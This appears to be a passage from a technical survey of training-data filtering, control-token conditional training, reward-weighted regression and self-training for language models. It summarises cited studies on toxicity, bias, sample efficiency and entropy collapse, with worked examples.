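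Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the effect of label noise by flipping the classifier's labels at random before training. When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in its error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal helped, since an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of the rest. Larger models could then learn the wanted skills from the remaining text, though the most aggressive filters reduced performance on everything.

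Errors are more harmful when they fall mainly on some kinds of text. Conditioning changes the share of any group of texts, such as a dialect or a topic, by a simple rule:

new share = old share × (the group's pass rate / the overall pass rate)

Filtering reduces a dialect's share of the data whenever the classifier rejects its texts more often than average, even if all of those texts are harmless. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) describe two studies from 2021 that raised this problem. Dodge and colleagues found that blocklists of sexual words also removed harmless text from queer people and sex educators. Xu and colleagues found that removing toxic language could make models worse at handling the language of minority groups, including minority dialects.

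More recent measurements suggest that the size and direction of the effect depend heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. A list of sexual vocabulary removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. By the rule above, this lowers the ratio of women to men by only about 2%. A quality filter, which keeps pages resembling a reference collection of web text, removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men, which raises the same ratio by about a fifth. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filters affect women most holds mainly for the filters aimed at toxic or sexual language.

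The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters on sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they can't be used in the rule to calculate how much text about each group a corpus loses.

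Two students also judged 500 sentences from the audit, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary flagged text may well be different. Still, some of the removals are hard to defend. For example, one classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. To train a multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) scores documents for toxicity in nine languages and removes the worst 5% in each. All nine languages then have the same pass rate, so their relative shares don't change, even if the classifier gives higher scores in Polish than in Portuguese. The method doesn't preserve a dialect's share within a language unless developers can identify the dialect and set a threshold for it too.

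### Documents, passages and tokens

A threshold can be applied to different units of text, and the choice of unit changes the target distribution. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence and discarded documents whose average score was too low. This rule keeps an abusive sentence in a long, otherwise civil document and discards a useful paragraph in a mostly abusive one.

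The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used splits long documents into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk crosses the threshold. This catches isolated passages but makes longer documents more likely to be rejected. If each chunk had an independent 2% chance of rejection, a document of ten chunks would pass 82% of the time and one of fifty chunks only 36%. The filter would therefore remove a larger share of books and long reports than of shorter documents.

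Removing only the offending passage avoids both problems, but it is no longer conditioning, because the edited document was never in the corpus. Rathi and Radford tried this with individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the closely related field of biology. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

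Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering also reduced the models' skill in biology less. Both kinds of filtering brought the models close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and neither noticeably hurt their scores on unrelated subjects. These models are small by current standards, but the effect grew with model size across the range tested.

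### Rare text and prompts outside the filtered distribution

The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original depends only on how much text the filter removes, not on its value. If a valuable kind of document makes up one in ten thousand, removing all of it adds about 0.0001 nats. An exponential tilt would make such documents rarer, whereas the filter gives them probability zero. A model trained on the filtered text can learn their content only from passages the filter missed.

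For dangerous knowledge, this is the purpose of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues continued training their filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, as an attacker with access to the model might. The models resisted relearning the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to read.

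Filtering works less well for behaviour. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then gave every model the same safety training and trained it briefly on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. After this, the model trained on the whole corpus complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained only on documents scored 0 complied with 43.8%.

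Conditioning may partly explain this. The filtered distribution determines how to continue an opening only if some text with that opening passes the filter. If the filter rejects every text that starts with a harmful request, the request has probability zero and the probabilities of replies to it are undefined. A real model still produces some reply, which depends on how it generalizes from other text. Maini and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

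The better models were trained on rewritten text in place of the removed documents. Adding explanatory versions of the moderately harmful documents reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests brought it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why the requests were harmful brought it to 20.0%. These additions supply replies where the filtered corpus has none, so the target is no longer the original corpus with a part removed.

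O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, and fails for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes influencing behaviour by adding synthetic documents to the corpus, and notes that this does not obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus.

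Rathi and Radford's results complicate this division, because the unit of filtering also affected behaviour. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary ones notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a whole subject is easy for a filtered model because it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Recognizing toxicity is harder, since toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text.

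### Labelling text instead of removing it

Conditional training keeps the whole corpus and adds a label to each text. A special token, called a control token, marks a text as good if its score reaches the threshold and as bad if it doesn't. The model learns to predict text given the label, and at generation the developer supplies the good label. In the notation used so far, the corpus is a mixture:

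π₀(x) = Z · π₀(x | good) + (1 − Z) · π₀(x | bad)

The first component is the filtered distribution p_t, and the second contains everything the filter would have removed. In the example, a model given the good label should answer B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a model given the bad label should always answer A. The target for generation is therefore the same as with filtering, but the model also learns grammar, facts and context from the rejected texts.

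Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked much better when they labeled each sentence or line instead of the whole document. With the finer labels, the model sees examples of acceptable text following an unacceptable beginning. Their models had only 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly preserved performance on language benchmarks.

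Filtering also greatly reduced unwanted text. But on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy code, it moved the model further from GPT-3, the reference for general ability, than any other method tested. Conditional training and, to a lesser degree, filtering made the generated vocabulary less varied, though neither caused variety to collapse.

Maini and colleagues extended the idea to their larger models. They inserted a warning token at random points in harmful documents, making up 5% of each document's length, and never in safe ones. During generation, a search procedure can estimate how likely the warning is to come next and drop the continuations where it is most likely. Models that saw the warnings throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% for models that saw them only in later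 fine-tuning.

Labelling bad data is a weaker defence than filtering it out when the user controls the model. The model still learns the rejected distribution, and a user who can write the control tokens may be able to sample from it by supplying the bad label. Conditional training is therefore better suited to preventing unprompted behaviour such as insults than to withholding knowledge an attacker would seek.

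## Weighting training examples by exponentiated reward

Developers can keep every example and multiply its contribution to the training objective by exp(r/β), instead of filtering by a threshold. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal proposed this for robot control in 2007 and called it reward-weighted regression, because it turns learning from rewards into weighted supervised learning.

### How the weights produce the target

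Let π₀ again stand for the distribution of the training texts. Ordinary training maximizes the average of log π_θ(x) over these texts. Reward-weighted regression maximizes

L(θ) = Σ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · log π_θ(x)

By the definition of the target, π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) equals Z · p*(x). Substituting this,

L(θ) = Z · Σ p*(x) · log π_θ(x) = −Z · [KL(p*‖π_θ) + H(p*)]

Z and the target's entropy H(p*) stay fixed during training, so maximizing L minimizes the forward KL from the tilted data distribution to the model. Z only scales the updates, so there is no need to compute it.

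Filtering is the case where passing texts get weight 1 and failing texts get weight 0. The same steps then give the forward KL to the filtered distribution. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both losses for fine-tuning on answers that a reward model has scored.

Exponential weights are never negative. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method for image generators, points out that training therefore still pushes the model toward low-reward examples, only less strongly. These examples can still lose probability because training pushes the model harder toward others. In the four-answer example at β = 1, each A has a weight of 1 and the average weight is 2.09, so A loses about half its probability.

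### Subtracting a value estimate

When the model answers prompts, each prompt has its own Z, and the weighted objective multiplies each prompt's KL by that Z. Prompts with high rewards then dominate training even if the model has nothing to learn from them. At β = 0.05, if every answer to an easy prompt earns 1, each of those answers weighs about 485 million times as much as an answer that earns 0 on a harder prompt.

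Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract an estimate of the average reward in each situation before exponentiating. The weight becomes exp((r − V)/β), where V is the estimate and r − V is the advantage. Because V is the same for all of a prompt's responses, subtracting it changes how much the prompt counts in training but not the prompt's target distribution.

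The subtraction is only a partial correction. Counting every prompt equally would also require dividing each prompt's weights by its Z, which stays above 1 after the subtraction and grows as the rewards spread out. Peng and colleagues drop this factor in deriving their final objective. That does no harm if the network can match the target on every prompt, but a network that can't will fit the prompts with widely varying rewards more closely.

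Peng and colleagues trained simulated robots on data from the robots' own earlier attempts. On a two-legged walking task, advantage-weighted regression reached an average return of 5,813, against 406 for reward-weighted regression. Subtracting V explains only part of the gap, because advantage-weighted regression also reused old attempts. When the researchers removed one component at a time, reusing data and subtracting V mattered most.

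### Effective sample size

A weighted dataset is worth less than its size suggests when a few examples carry most of the weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe the usual measure of this loss, the number of samples drawn directly from the target that would give an equally accurate estimate. Statisticians nearly always compute it with an approximation that goes back to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong:

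ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The ESS is N if all N examples have equal weights and 1 if one example has all the weight. For a large dataset, ESS/N approaches Z²/E[w²], where the expectation is over the data. In the four-answer example at β = 1, Z is 2.09 and E[w²] is 6.55, so this share is 67%. The table gives the share for other weightings.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B and C | Weight of D | D's share of the target | Expected reward | ESS/N |
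|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.55 | 100% |
| Filter at t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 50% |
| β = 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 18% | 0.94 | 67% |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 42% | 1.34 | 25% |
| β = 0.25 | 1 | 54.6 | 2,981 | 86% | 1.85 | 7% |
| β = 0.25, weights capped at 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 1.05 | 55% |
| β = 0.25, V = 0.55 subtracted, capped at 20 | 0.11 | 6.0 | 20 | 26% | 1.25 | 39% |

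Each training update is a weighted average over a batch, so the share indicates how much of the batch determines the update. At β = 0.25, twenty examples in the base proportions are equivalent to about 1.4 equally weighted examples, because the single D has 86% of the weight. The other nineteen still require computation.

The share is at most exp(−KL(p*‖π₀)). A filter reaches this limit, and an exponential tilt falls below it. The limit shrinks exponentially as the target moves away from the data, the same obstacle Chatterjee and Diaconis found for importance sampling. A model trained on a strongly tilted fixed dataset therefore learns from only a small share of the examples, however large the dataset is.

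Elvira and colleagues warn that the approximation can be badly wrong. It depends only on the weights in the sample, so it doesn't account for likely regions of the target that the sample missed. At β = 0.25, the earlier batch of ten As, six Bs and four Cs has an apparent effective size of 10.4, compared with 1.4 for a batch that contains a D, even though D makes up most of the target and the first batch has none.

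### Why practitioners clip the weights

Peng and colleagues found that occasional very large weights could make the updates explode, so they capped every weight at 20. Capping raises the effective sample size by changing the target distribution. At β = 0.25, the cap gives B, C and D the same weight of 20, and the result is close to the filtered distribution, with D at 10% instead of 86%.

The cap also makes the target depend on the value estimate, because adding a constant to every reward changes how many weights reach the cap. Subtracting the average reward of 0.55 first brings B and C below the cap, and D's share rises to 26%.

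Later uses cap the weights even lower. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), a comparison of weighting, filtering and quality labels for robot policies, weights each moment of a demonstration by exp(10Δ), capped at 2, where Δ is a quality score. Every moment with a score above about 0.07 gets the same weight, so the weighting favors decent moments over poor ones but gives excellent moments no extra weight.

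### Sampling documents in proportion to their score

Developers can also draw examples with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and train on them without weighting the loss, which gives the same average update. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot-learning competition, calls this "equivalent in expectation, but more data-efficient", because the computer almost never loads examples that would have had little weight. The paper limits advantages to between −2 and 2, so no example is more than about 55 times as likely as another.

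Sampling examples in proportion to their weights saves computation but adds no information. If a few examples have most of the weight, the sampler draws them repeatedly. The formula for effective sample size then gives the full N, because the drawn examples all have equal weight. Elvira and colleagues note that this happens even when every draw is a copy of the same example.

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, applied the idea to pretraining. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better on one of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, or the expertise a reader needs. They trained a smaller model on 250,000 comparisons per criterion to give each text a rating s, then used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens. They sampled 30 billion tokens from the corpus, choosing texts with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), and trained models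 with 1.3 billion parameters on them from scratch.

Here τ plays the role of β. Wettig and colleagues show that the resulting distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, when training starts from a model of the whole corpus and uses the rating as the reward.

They also sampled without replacement, so no document appeared twice. This changes the target when the tilt is strong. As τ approaches zero, the sampler picks documents in order of rating, so the limit is top-k selection, a filter that keeps the k highest-rated documents. They kept the corpus's proportions of web pages, books, code and other domains, so each domain has its own Z.

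The results for educational value show what the milder tilt preserved. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over ten tasks.

| Selection | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9% |
| Top-k | 10.59 | 46.7% |
| τ = 1 | 9.08 | 46.7% |
| τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7% |
| Random, with 50% more data | 8.46 | 46.8% |

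Top-k selection gained as much accuracy on average, but it did worse than random selection on some tasks and much worse at predicting ordinary text. The model trained at τ = 2 beat random selection on all ten tasks. Wettig and colleagues had scaled the ratings to a variance of 1, so at τ = 2 a document rated one standard deviation above another is only 1.65 times as likely to be drawn. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is about 78% of the actual sample size at τ = 2 and 37% at τ = 1.

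The gentler tilt also distorted the mix of topics less. Wettig and colleagues selected a tenth of a set of web pages for writing style, so the selection would keep 10% of the pages on a topic it didn't favour or disfavour. It kept 14% of the pages about art and galleries at τ = 2 and 31% under top-k. Even at τ = 2, selecting for required expertise kept 21% of pages by research associates but only 6% of those by people who described themselves with the word "mommy".

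*MLLM-Selector* (2025) used the same kind of sampling to choose training data for models that answer questions about images, based on a score for how much the model needed each example. The middle setting, τ = 1, did best on four of six benchmarks.

### The 2023 comparison of pretraining objectives

In the 2023 study that also tested control tokens, Korbak and colleagues compared these methods by training the same GPT-2-sized model from scratch, once with the standard objective and once with each of five objectives that use feedback.

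Each of the three tasks had its own reward. For offensive language, it was minus a classifier's probability that a sentence was toxic. For privacy, it was minus the number of pieces of personal information, such as names and email addresses, per character. For Python code, it was minus the number of violations of the language's style guide per character. For evaluation, 4,096 texts from each model were scored in the same way. General ability was measured by estimating the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from its code-writing relative Codex, to the trained model.

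| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards the document | Best or second-best at reducing unwanted text, with the largest loss of ability on privacy and code |
| Conditional training | Keeps it with a "bad" label | Best on both measures for toxicity, and no method beat it on both measures in the other tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Trains the model to make its tokens less likely | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other two |
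| Reward-weighted regression | Keeps it with a lower weight | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Same, after subtracting a learned value estimate | About the same as reward-weighted regression |

Conditional training performed best overall. It was slightly better than standard training at predicting the last word of a passage, and after fine-tuning it came closest to standard training on a suite of language-understanding tasks. But filtering and both kinds of weighting matched or beat it at writing working programs.

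They also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output over ten rounds, and it could build on its earlier successes. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall, although unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on privacy. Every model's output kept getting worse up to the tenth round.

The weighted objectives' poor results are weaker evidence against weighting than they seem, because the tilts were mild. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 with rewards between −1 and 0, so even the most toxic sentence had 37% of the weight of a clean one. For privacy, the reward-weighted run used β = 10, so a 100-character sentence containing one email address had a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999, almost the same as in standard training.

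Effective sample size does not explain the choice of β. Most sentences in the corpus were clean, so a β of 0.2 on toxicity would have cut the most toxic sentences to under 1% of a clean sentence's weight and still left most of the data effective. Korbak and colleagues chose β based on results, so either they did not try such values or those values did worse for another reason. The loss of ability may come partly from the training setup. In the toxicity runs, both weighted objectives used batches of 1,024, while the others used 64, so the weighted runs made about a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text.

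The weights were also applied to individual sentences or lines, which makes the target slightly different from p*. Each sentence's distribution is tilted given the text before it, but an opening that tends to lead to something bad does not become less likely for that reason.

Another experiment compared feedback throughout pretraining with feedback only at the end. On the privacy task, the average score for unwanted content was 0.0013 for the model that used conditional training from the start, 0.0018 for one that used it only for the last half of its tokens, and 0.0023 for one that used it only for the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left it out because it did not match supervised fine-tuning. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats conditional training as one of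 several ways to condition a model on what people prefer.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Maini and colleagues' results with warning tokens show that the case for labelling text and starting early also applies to larger models. Rathi and Radford cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that saw a smaller amount of toxic text in pretraining were worse at recognizing it, which supports keeping such text in the corpus in some form.

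In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two labels with 844, each describing a feature of the coming passage. They found these features automatically in the internal activity of another language model, so developers don't have to decide before pretraining which few properties they will want to control. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the text cannot alter them.

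They argue that an ordinary model infers from the context what kind of text it is in, so whoever writes the context can change its behaviour. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts that defeated attempts to control comparable open models through prompting or direct changes to their internal activity. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a model of the same size that was trained the same way but lacked the separate channel. This is better evidence for the design than comparisons with models trained on other data.

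The loss of ability looks less general than it did in 2023. Wettig and colleagues improved accuracy by tilting the corpus, probably because their scores measured something useful for learning, whereas politeness and tidy formatting have little to do with the skills that benchmarks test. Their results also cast doubt on the 2023 measure of ability, the KL from GPT-3 to the model, which equals the model's average loss on GPT-3's text up to a constant. They found that this kind of loss was a poor guide to task performance when models were trained on different data. Selecting for writing style gave their lowest perplexity at that budget but almost no gain in accuracy.

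Language model pretraining still uses loss weighting, though not always with rewards. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives each domain a weight that falls as the model's loss on it rises, then rescales the weights to average 1 to keep the overall size of the updates the same. On a mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, the automatic weights settled at a ratio between 1:2 and 1:3, and the final model was competitive with one trained at a fixed 1:2. Because every text in a domain has the same weight, this method changes each domain's share of the target distribution but not the relative probabilities of texts within a domain.

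## Tilting a training corpus and tilting a model's own samples

The last two sections let π₀ stand for the texts in a corpus. After pretraining, π₀ usually means the model itself, and developers filter or weight texts that the model has written. The formula is the same, but the targets differ. With p_D for the distribution of human-written texts,

corpus target: p_D(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

model target: π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

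Tilting the corpus and tilting the model's own samples would give the same distribution if the model matched the corpus perfectly, so they differ only where it doesn't. Tilting multiplies the base distribution's probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero. A corpus may contain a proof that the model could never have written, and giving that proof a large weight lets the model learn from it. If the model would write the proof once in a million tries, the tilt from the four-answer example, with a reward of 2 at β = 1, would raise this to about 3.5 in a million, which is still too rare for the proof to appear in any practical number of samples.

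The model also makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as an impossible step in the middle of a fluent solution. Tilting the model's own samples removes these mistakes only if the reward detects them. A tilted corpus contains human errors instead.

A large advantage of model samples is that a model can write hundreds of answers to a given prompt, while a corpus seldom holds more than a few. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RAFT* that a fixed dataset would have to cover everything the best possible model might write, which is infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

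### Sample, score, keep, fine-tune, repeat

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied this loop to reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on it, sampled from the fine-tuned model, and repeated the process. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly.

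Problems the model could not solve produced no training examples, so the loop stalled on them. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Accuracy rose to 72.5%, and the share of training questions used rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. The hint adds information from outside the model, so the target is no longer the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. GPT-2 was not capable enough to start the loop, even on arithmetic.

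Bad reasoning also passed the filter, which checks only the final answer. With five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time. Sampling more varied reasoning let more bad reasoning through, and the resulting models performed worse.

Dong and colleagues replaced the known answers with a learned reward. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, sampled K responses to each from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and fine-tuned it on the best response to each prompt. With K = 32, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for their reinforcement learning baseline. The vocabulary became slightly richer, but that measures variety across all the responses together, so it would not detect a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

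Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, kept the best of 16 answers and added a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. Over a wide range of settings, reward rose in 85% of their runs but in only 15% of the reinforcement learning runs.

### What one round minimizes

A checker that accepts or rejects the model's own samples works like a filter on a corpus, with Z now the base model's pass rate. By the argument in the previous section, fine-tuning on the accepted samples minimizes the forward KL to the filtered base model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) takes the filtered base model as its explicit target and shows that one method of minimizing the forward KL to it reduces to this kind of fine-tuning when all the samples come from the base model.

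The target distribution depends on how answers are sampled and selected. If developers keep every answer that passes, prompts again count in proportion to their Z, so a problem that the model solves 80% of the time counts eighty times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Keeping one answer per prompt removes that imbalance. Zelikman and colleagues sampled close to the model's most likely answer, so their training data left out most other correct solutions the model could produce.

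### Repeated rounds lower the temperature

If the model matches its target exactly after each round, and the next round tilts the new model, the exponents add up:

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β)

After k rounds, the model matches the target distribution for temperature β/k. A developer who picks β = 1 and runs five rounds ends up at β = 0.2, where answer D has 94% of the probability and the KL to the base model is 2.65 nats, instead of 0.20 at β = 1. Reweighting a fixed corpus five times doesn't have this effect, because each round starts from the same texts.

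*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model of how people use image generators, in which a user sees K images and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). It proves that, as K grows, a round of retraining on the picks becomes a tilt at β = 1, and t rounds become equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 1/t. People already publish their favourite generated images, so later models trained on the web may be tilted this way even if no developer chose a β.

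Repeatedly keeping the best of K samples compounds faster. Two exact rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-64, and ten are equivalent to keeping the best of about a billion. Real training falls far short of this. In one of Dong and colleagues' runs, the best of eight answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, while the trained model averaged only 2.14 when training levelled off, typically after 15 to 18 rounds. The two figures may use different sampling settings, but training seems to have achieved less than one exact round.

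A pass-or-fail filter doesn't compound. After one exact round every sample passes, so another round changes nothing. Later rounds helped Zelikman and colleagues because each fit was partial and because practice on solved problems carried over to unsolved ones. Drawing every round's samples from the base model resets the temperature, but restarting from the original weights each round, as they did, does not, because the samples still come from the latest model. Dong and colleagues instead subtract β · log(π_θ/π₀) from each answer's reward before ranking, which penalizes answers that have already become more likely.

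### Rare answers drop out of finite samples

A batch of 20 draws from the base model misses D 36% of the time. In importance sampling, this spoils one estimate. If the model is repeatedly trained on its own samples, the omission can be permanent, because a model that fits the batch exactly gives D zero probability and no later round can sample it, however high its reward.

A model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses variety even without a reward. Suppose all four answers score the same, so an exact tilt would change nothing, and each round fits the model exactly to 20 samples from the previous round's model. Each answer keeps its share on average, but the probability that two random answers differ shrinks on average by a twentieth per round, from 0.64 at the start to 0.38 after ten rounds and 0.05 after fifty. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Eventually only one answer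 is left, which is A half the time and D one time in twenty. Language models lose variety more slowly because their training takes small steps and they never give a text zero probability.

### Noise at the point where training should stop

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, derive a similar drift for networks that learn in small steps. They distinguish methods with a fixed target, such as pretraining, from methods whose target moves with the model. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, they take the target to be the current model's own correct answers, π_θ⁺. The forward KL from π_θ⁺ to π_θ is −log ρ, where ρ is the model's success rate, so raising the success rate on a problem is the same as matching the model to its own correct answers. An ideal update keeps the proportions among correct answers the same,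 so π_θ⁺ doesn't change, but real updates add noise.

Their variance result concerns a model that already equals its target. If we fine-tune it on m samples from the target, the gradient is zero on average, but the gradient from any one batch usually isn't. Its covariance is 1/m times the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to its parameters. Training on a batch without D lowers D's probability, even though that probability was already correct. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the samples and a teacher model scores them. This method has no such noise when the two models agree, because it weights each sample by the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is then zero for every sample.

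Away from that point the comparison can reverse. Huang and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter students to imitate slightly better versions of themselves, and on-policy distillation beat fine-tuning on the teacher's answers by half a point to a point in average maths accuracy. With a weak student and a much stronger teacher, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 15% to 47%, while on-policy distillation lowered it to 3%. Each comparison used a single random seed.

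They then let the target move. In iterative self-distillation, every answer earns a reward of 1, and at each step the model trains on fresh samples of its own. The expected parameters after a step equal the current ones, so nothing pushes the model in any direction on average. Entropy still falls on average, provided that it is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. On a dome-shaped curve, steps of equal size to either side have an average height below the starting point. If the curvature is at least μ, the expected loss per step is at least

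μ · η² · Tr(F) / 2m

where η is the step size and Tr(F) is the total Fisher information. Smaller steps do therefore help. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps roughly halves this loss, and so does doubling the batch.

The theorem depends on the concavity condition, which can fail. In the simplest model, with two answers and one adjustable score, the condition holds only while the likelier answer has less than about 82% of the probability. Beyond that, the same noise raises entropy on average in the next small step. The theorem therefore explains how narrowing starts better than how it ends, and the case for a steady long-run decline in entropy rests more on the experiments.

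In those experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained on its own answers to school maths problems, and its entropy fluctuated but trended downward. Huang and colleagues also reversed the sign, so that each sampled answer became less likely. The theorem's prediction stays the same because the noise still averages to zero, although penalising common answers most often might be expected to raise entropy. They report rare but steep drops in entropy that outweigh the frequent rises.

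Reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract an average reward before each update, which reduces the noise and leaves the average update nearly unchanged. When Huang and colleagues removed this step, entropy fell further while training reward ended up similar. This is fairly direct evidence that noise contributes to the collapse in entropy, though not of how much it contributes.

### A KL penalty on correct answers only

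Falling entropy is not always a loss of useful variety. Huang and colleagues split it into three parts:

H(π_θ) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(π_θ⁺) + (1 − ρ) · H(π_θ⁻)

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome and π_θ⁻ is the distribution of wrong answers. In their runs, wrong answers had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model that became more accurate lost total entropy even if its correct answers stayed as varied as before.

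An ordinary KL penalty penalizes both changes. In the example, filtering out A doubles the probabilities of B, C and D, which gives a KL of 0.69 nats even though their proportions stay the same. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, KL(π_θ⁺‖π₀⁺), which compares the two models' distributions over correct answers only, each rescaled to sum to one. It is zero for the filtered model and 2.30 for a model that always answers D. Because this penalty ignores accuracy, the penalized objective with any positive coefficient is highest for the filtered base model, which is always right and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. The optimum under an ordinary KL penalty leaves some probability on wrong answers.

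To estimate it, they take log(π_θ/π₀) for each correct answer in a group and subtract the average over the correct answers, which cancels the gain that all of them share. The penalty does not apply to wrong answers. It also has no effect in a group with fewer than two correct answers. They used four answers per prompt, so the hardest problems, which are the least likely to get two correct answers, are protected least. The penalty is also a reverse KL, which is only 0.11 nats when the model drops D entirely and keeps B and C in proportion.

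When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on competition maths, it gained little reward under a strong ordinary penalty and more under the conditional one. After 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty with coefficient 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary one with coefficient 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. The model trained with no penalty did best on problems like the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. On those harder problems, the conditional penalty did better than an ordinary one of similar strength. Huang and colleagues tested the conditional penalty only on this small model.

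### When human text stops the narrowing

Other recent work also finds that training a model repeatedly on its own samples without safeguards narrows its output. *SIFR* (2026), on image-style generators, finds that repeatedly tilting a model's own samples concentrates them near the highest rewards until the distribution collapses. For text, *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that unchecked recursive training degrades the structural richness of language. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from Olmo 3, a family with public training data, and found that the same training method led to different levels of diversity depending on the data used before it.

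Mixing in human text at every round sets a lower bound on the probability of each text. If a share h of each round's data is human text and the model fits the mixture exactly, the model gives every text at least h times its probability in the human corpus. The KL divergence from the corpus to the model is therefore at most −log h, which is 0.41 nats when two thirds of the data is human. The table applies this to the four-answer example, with the base distribution standing in for human text.

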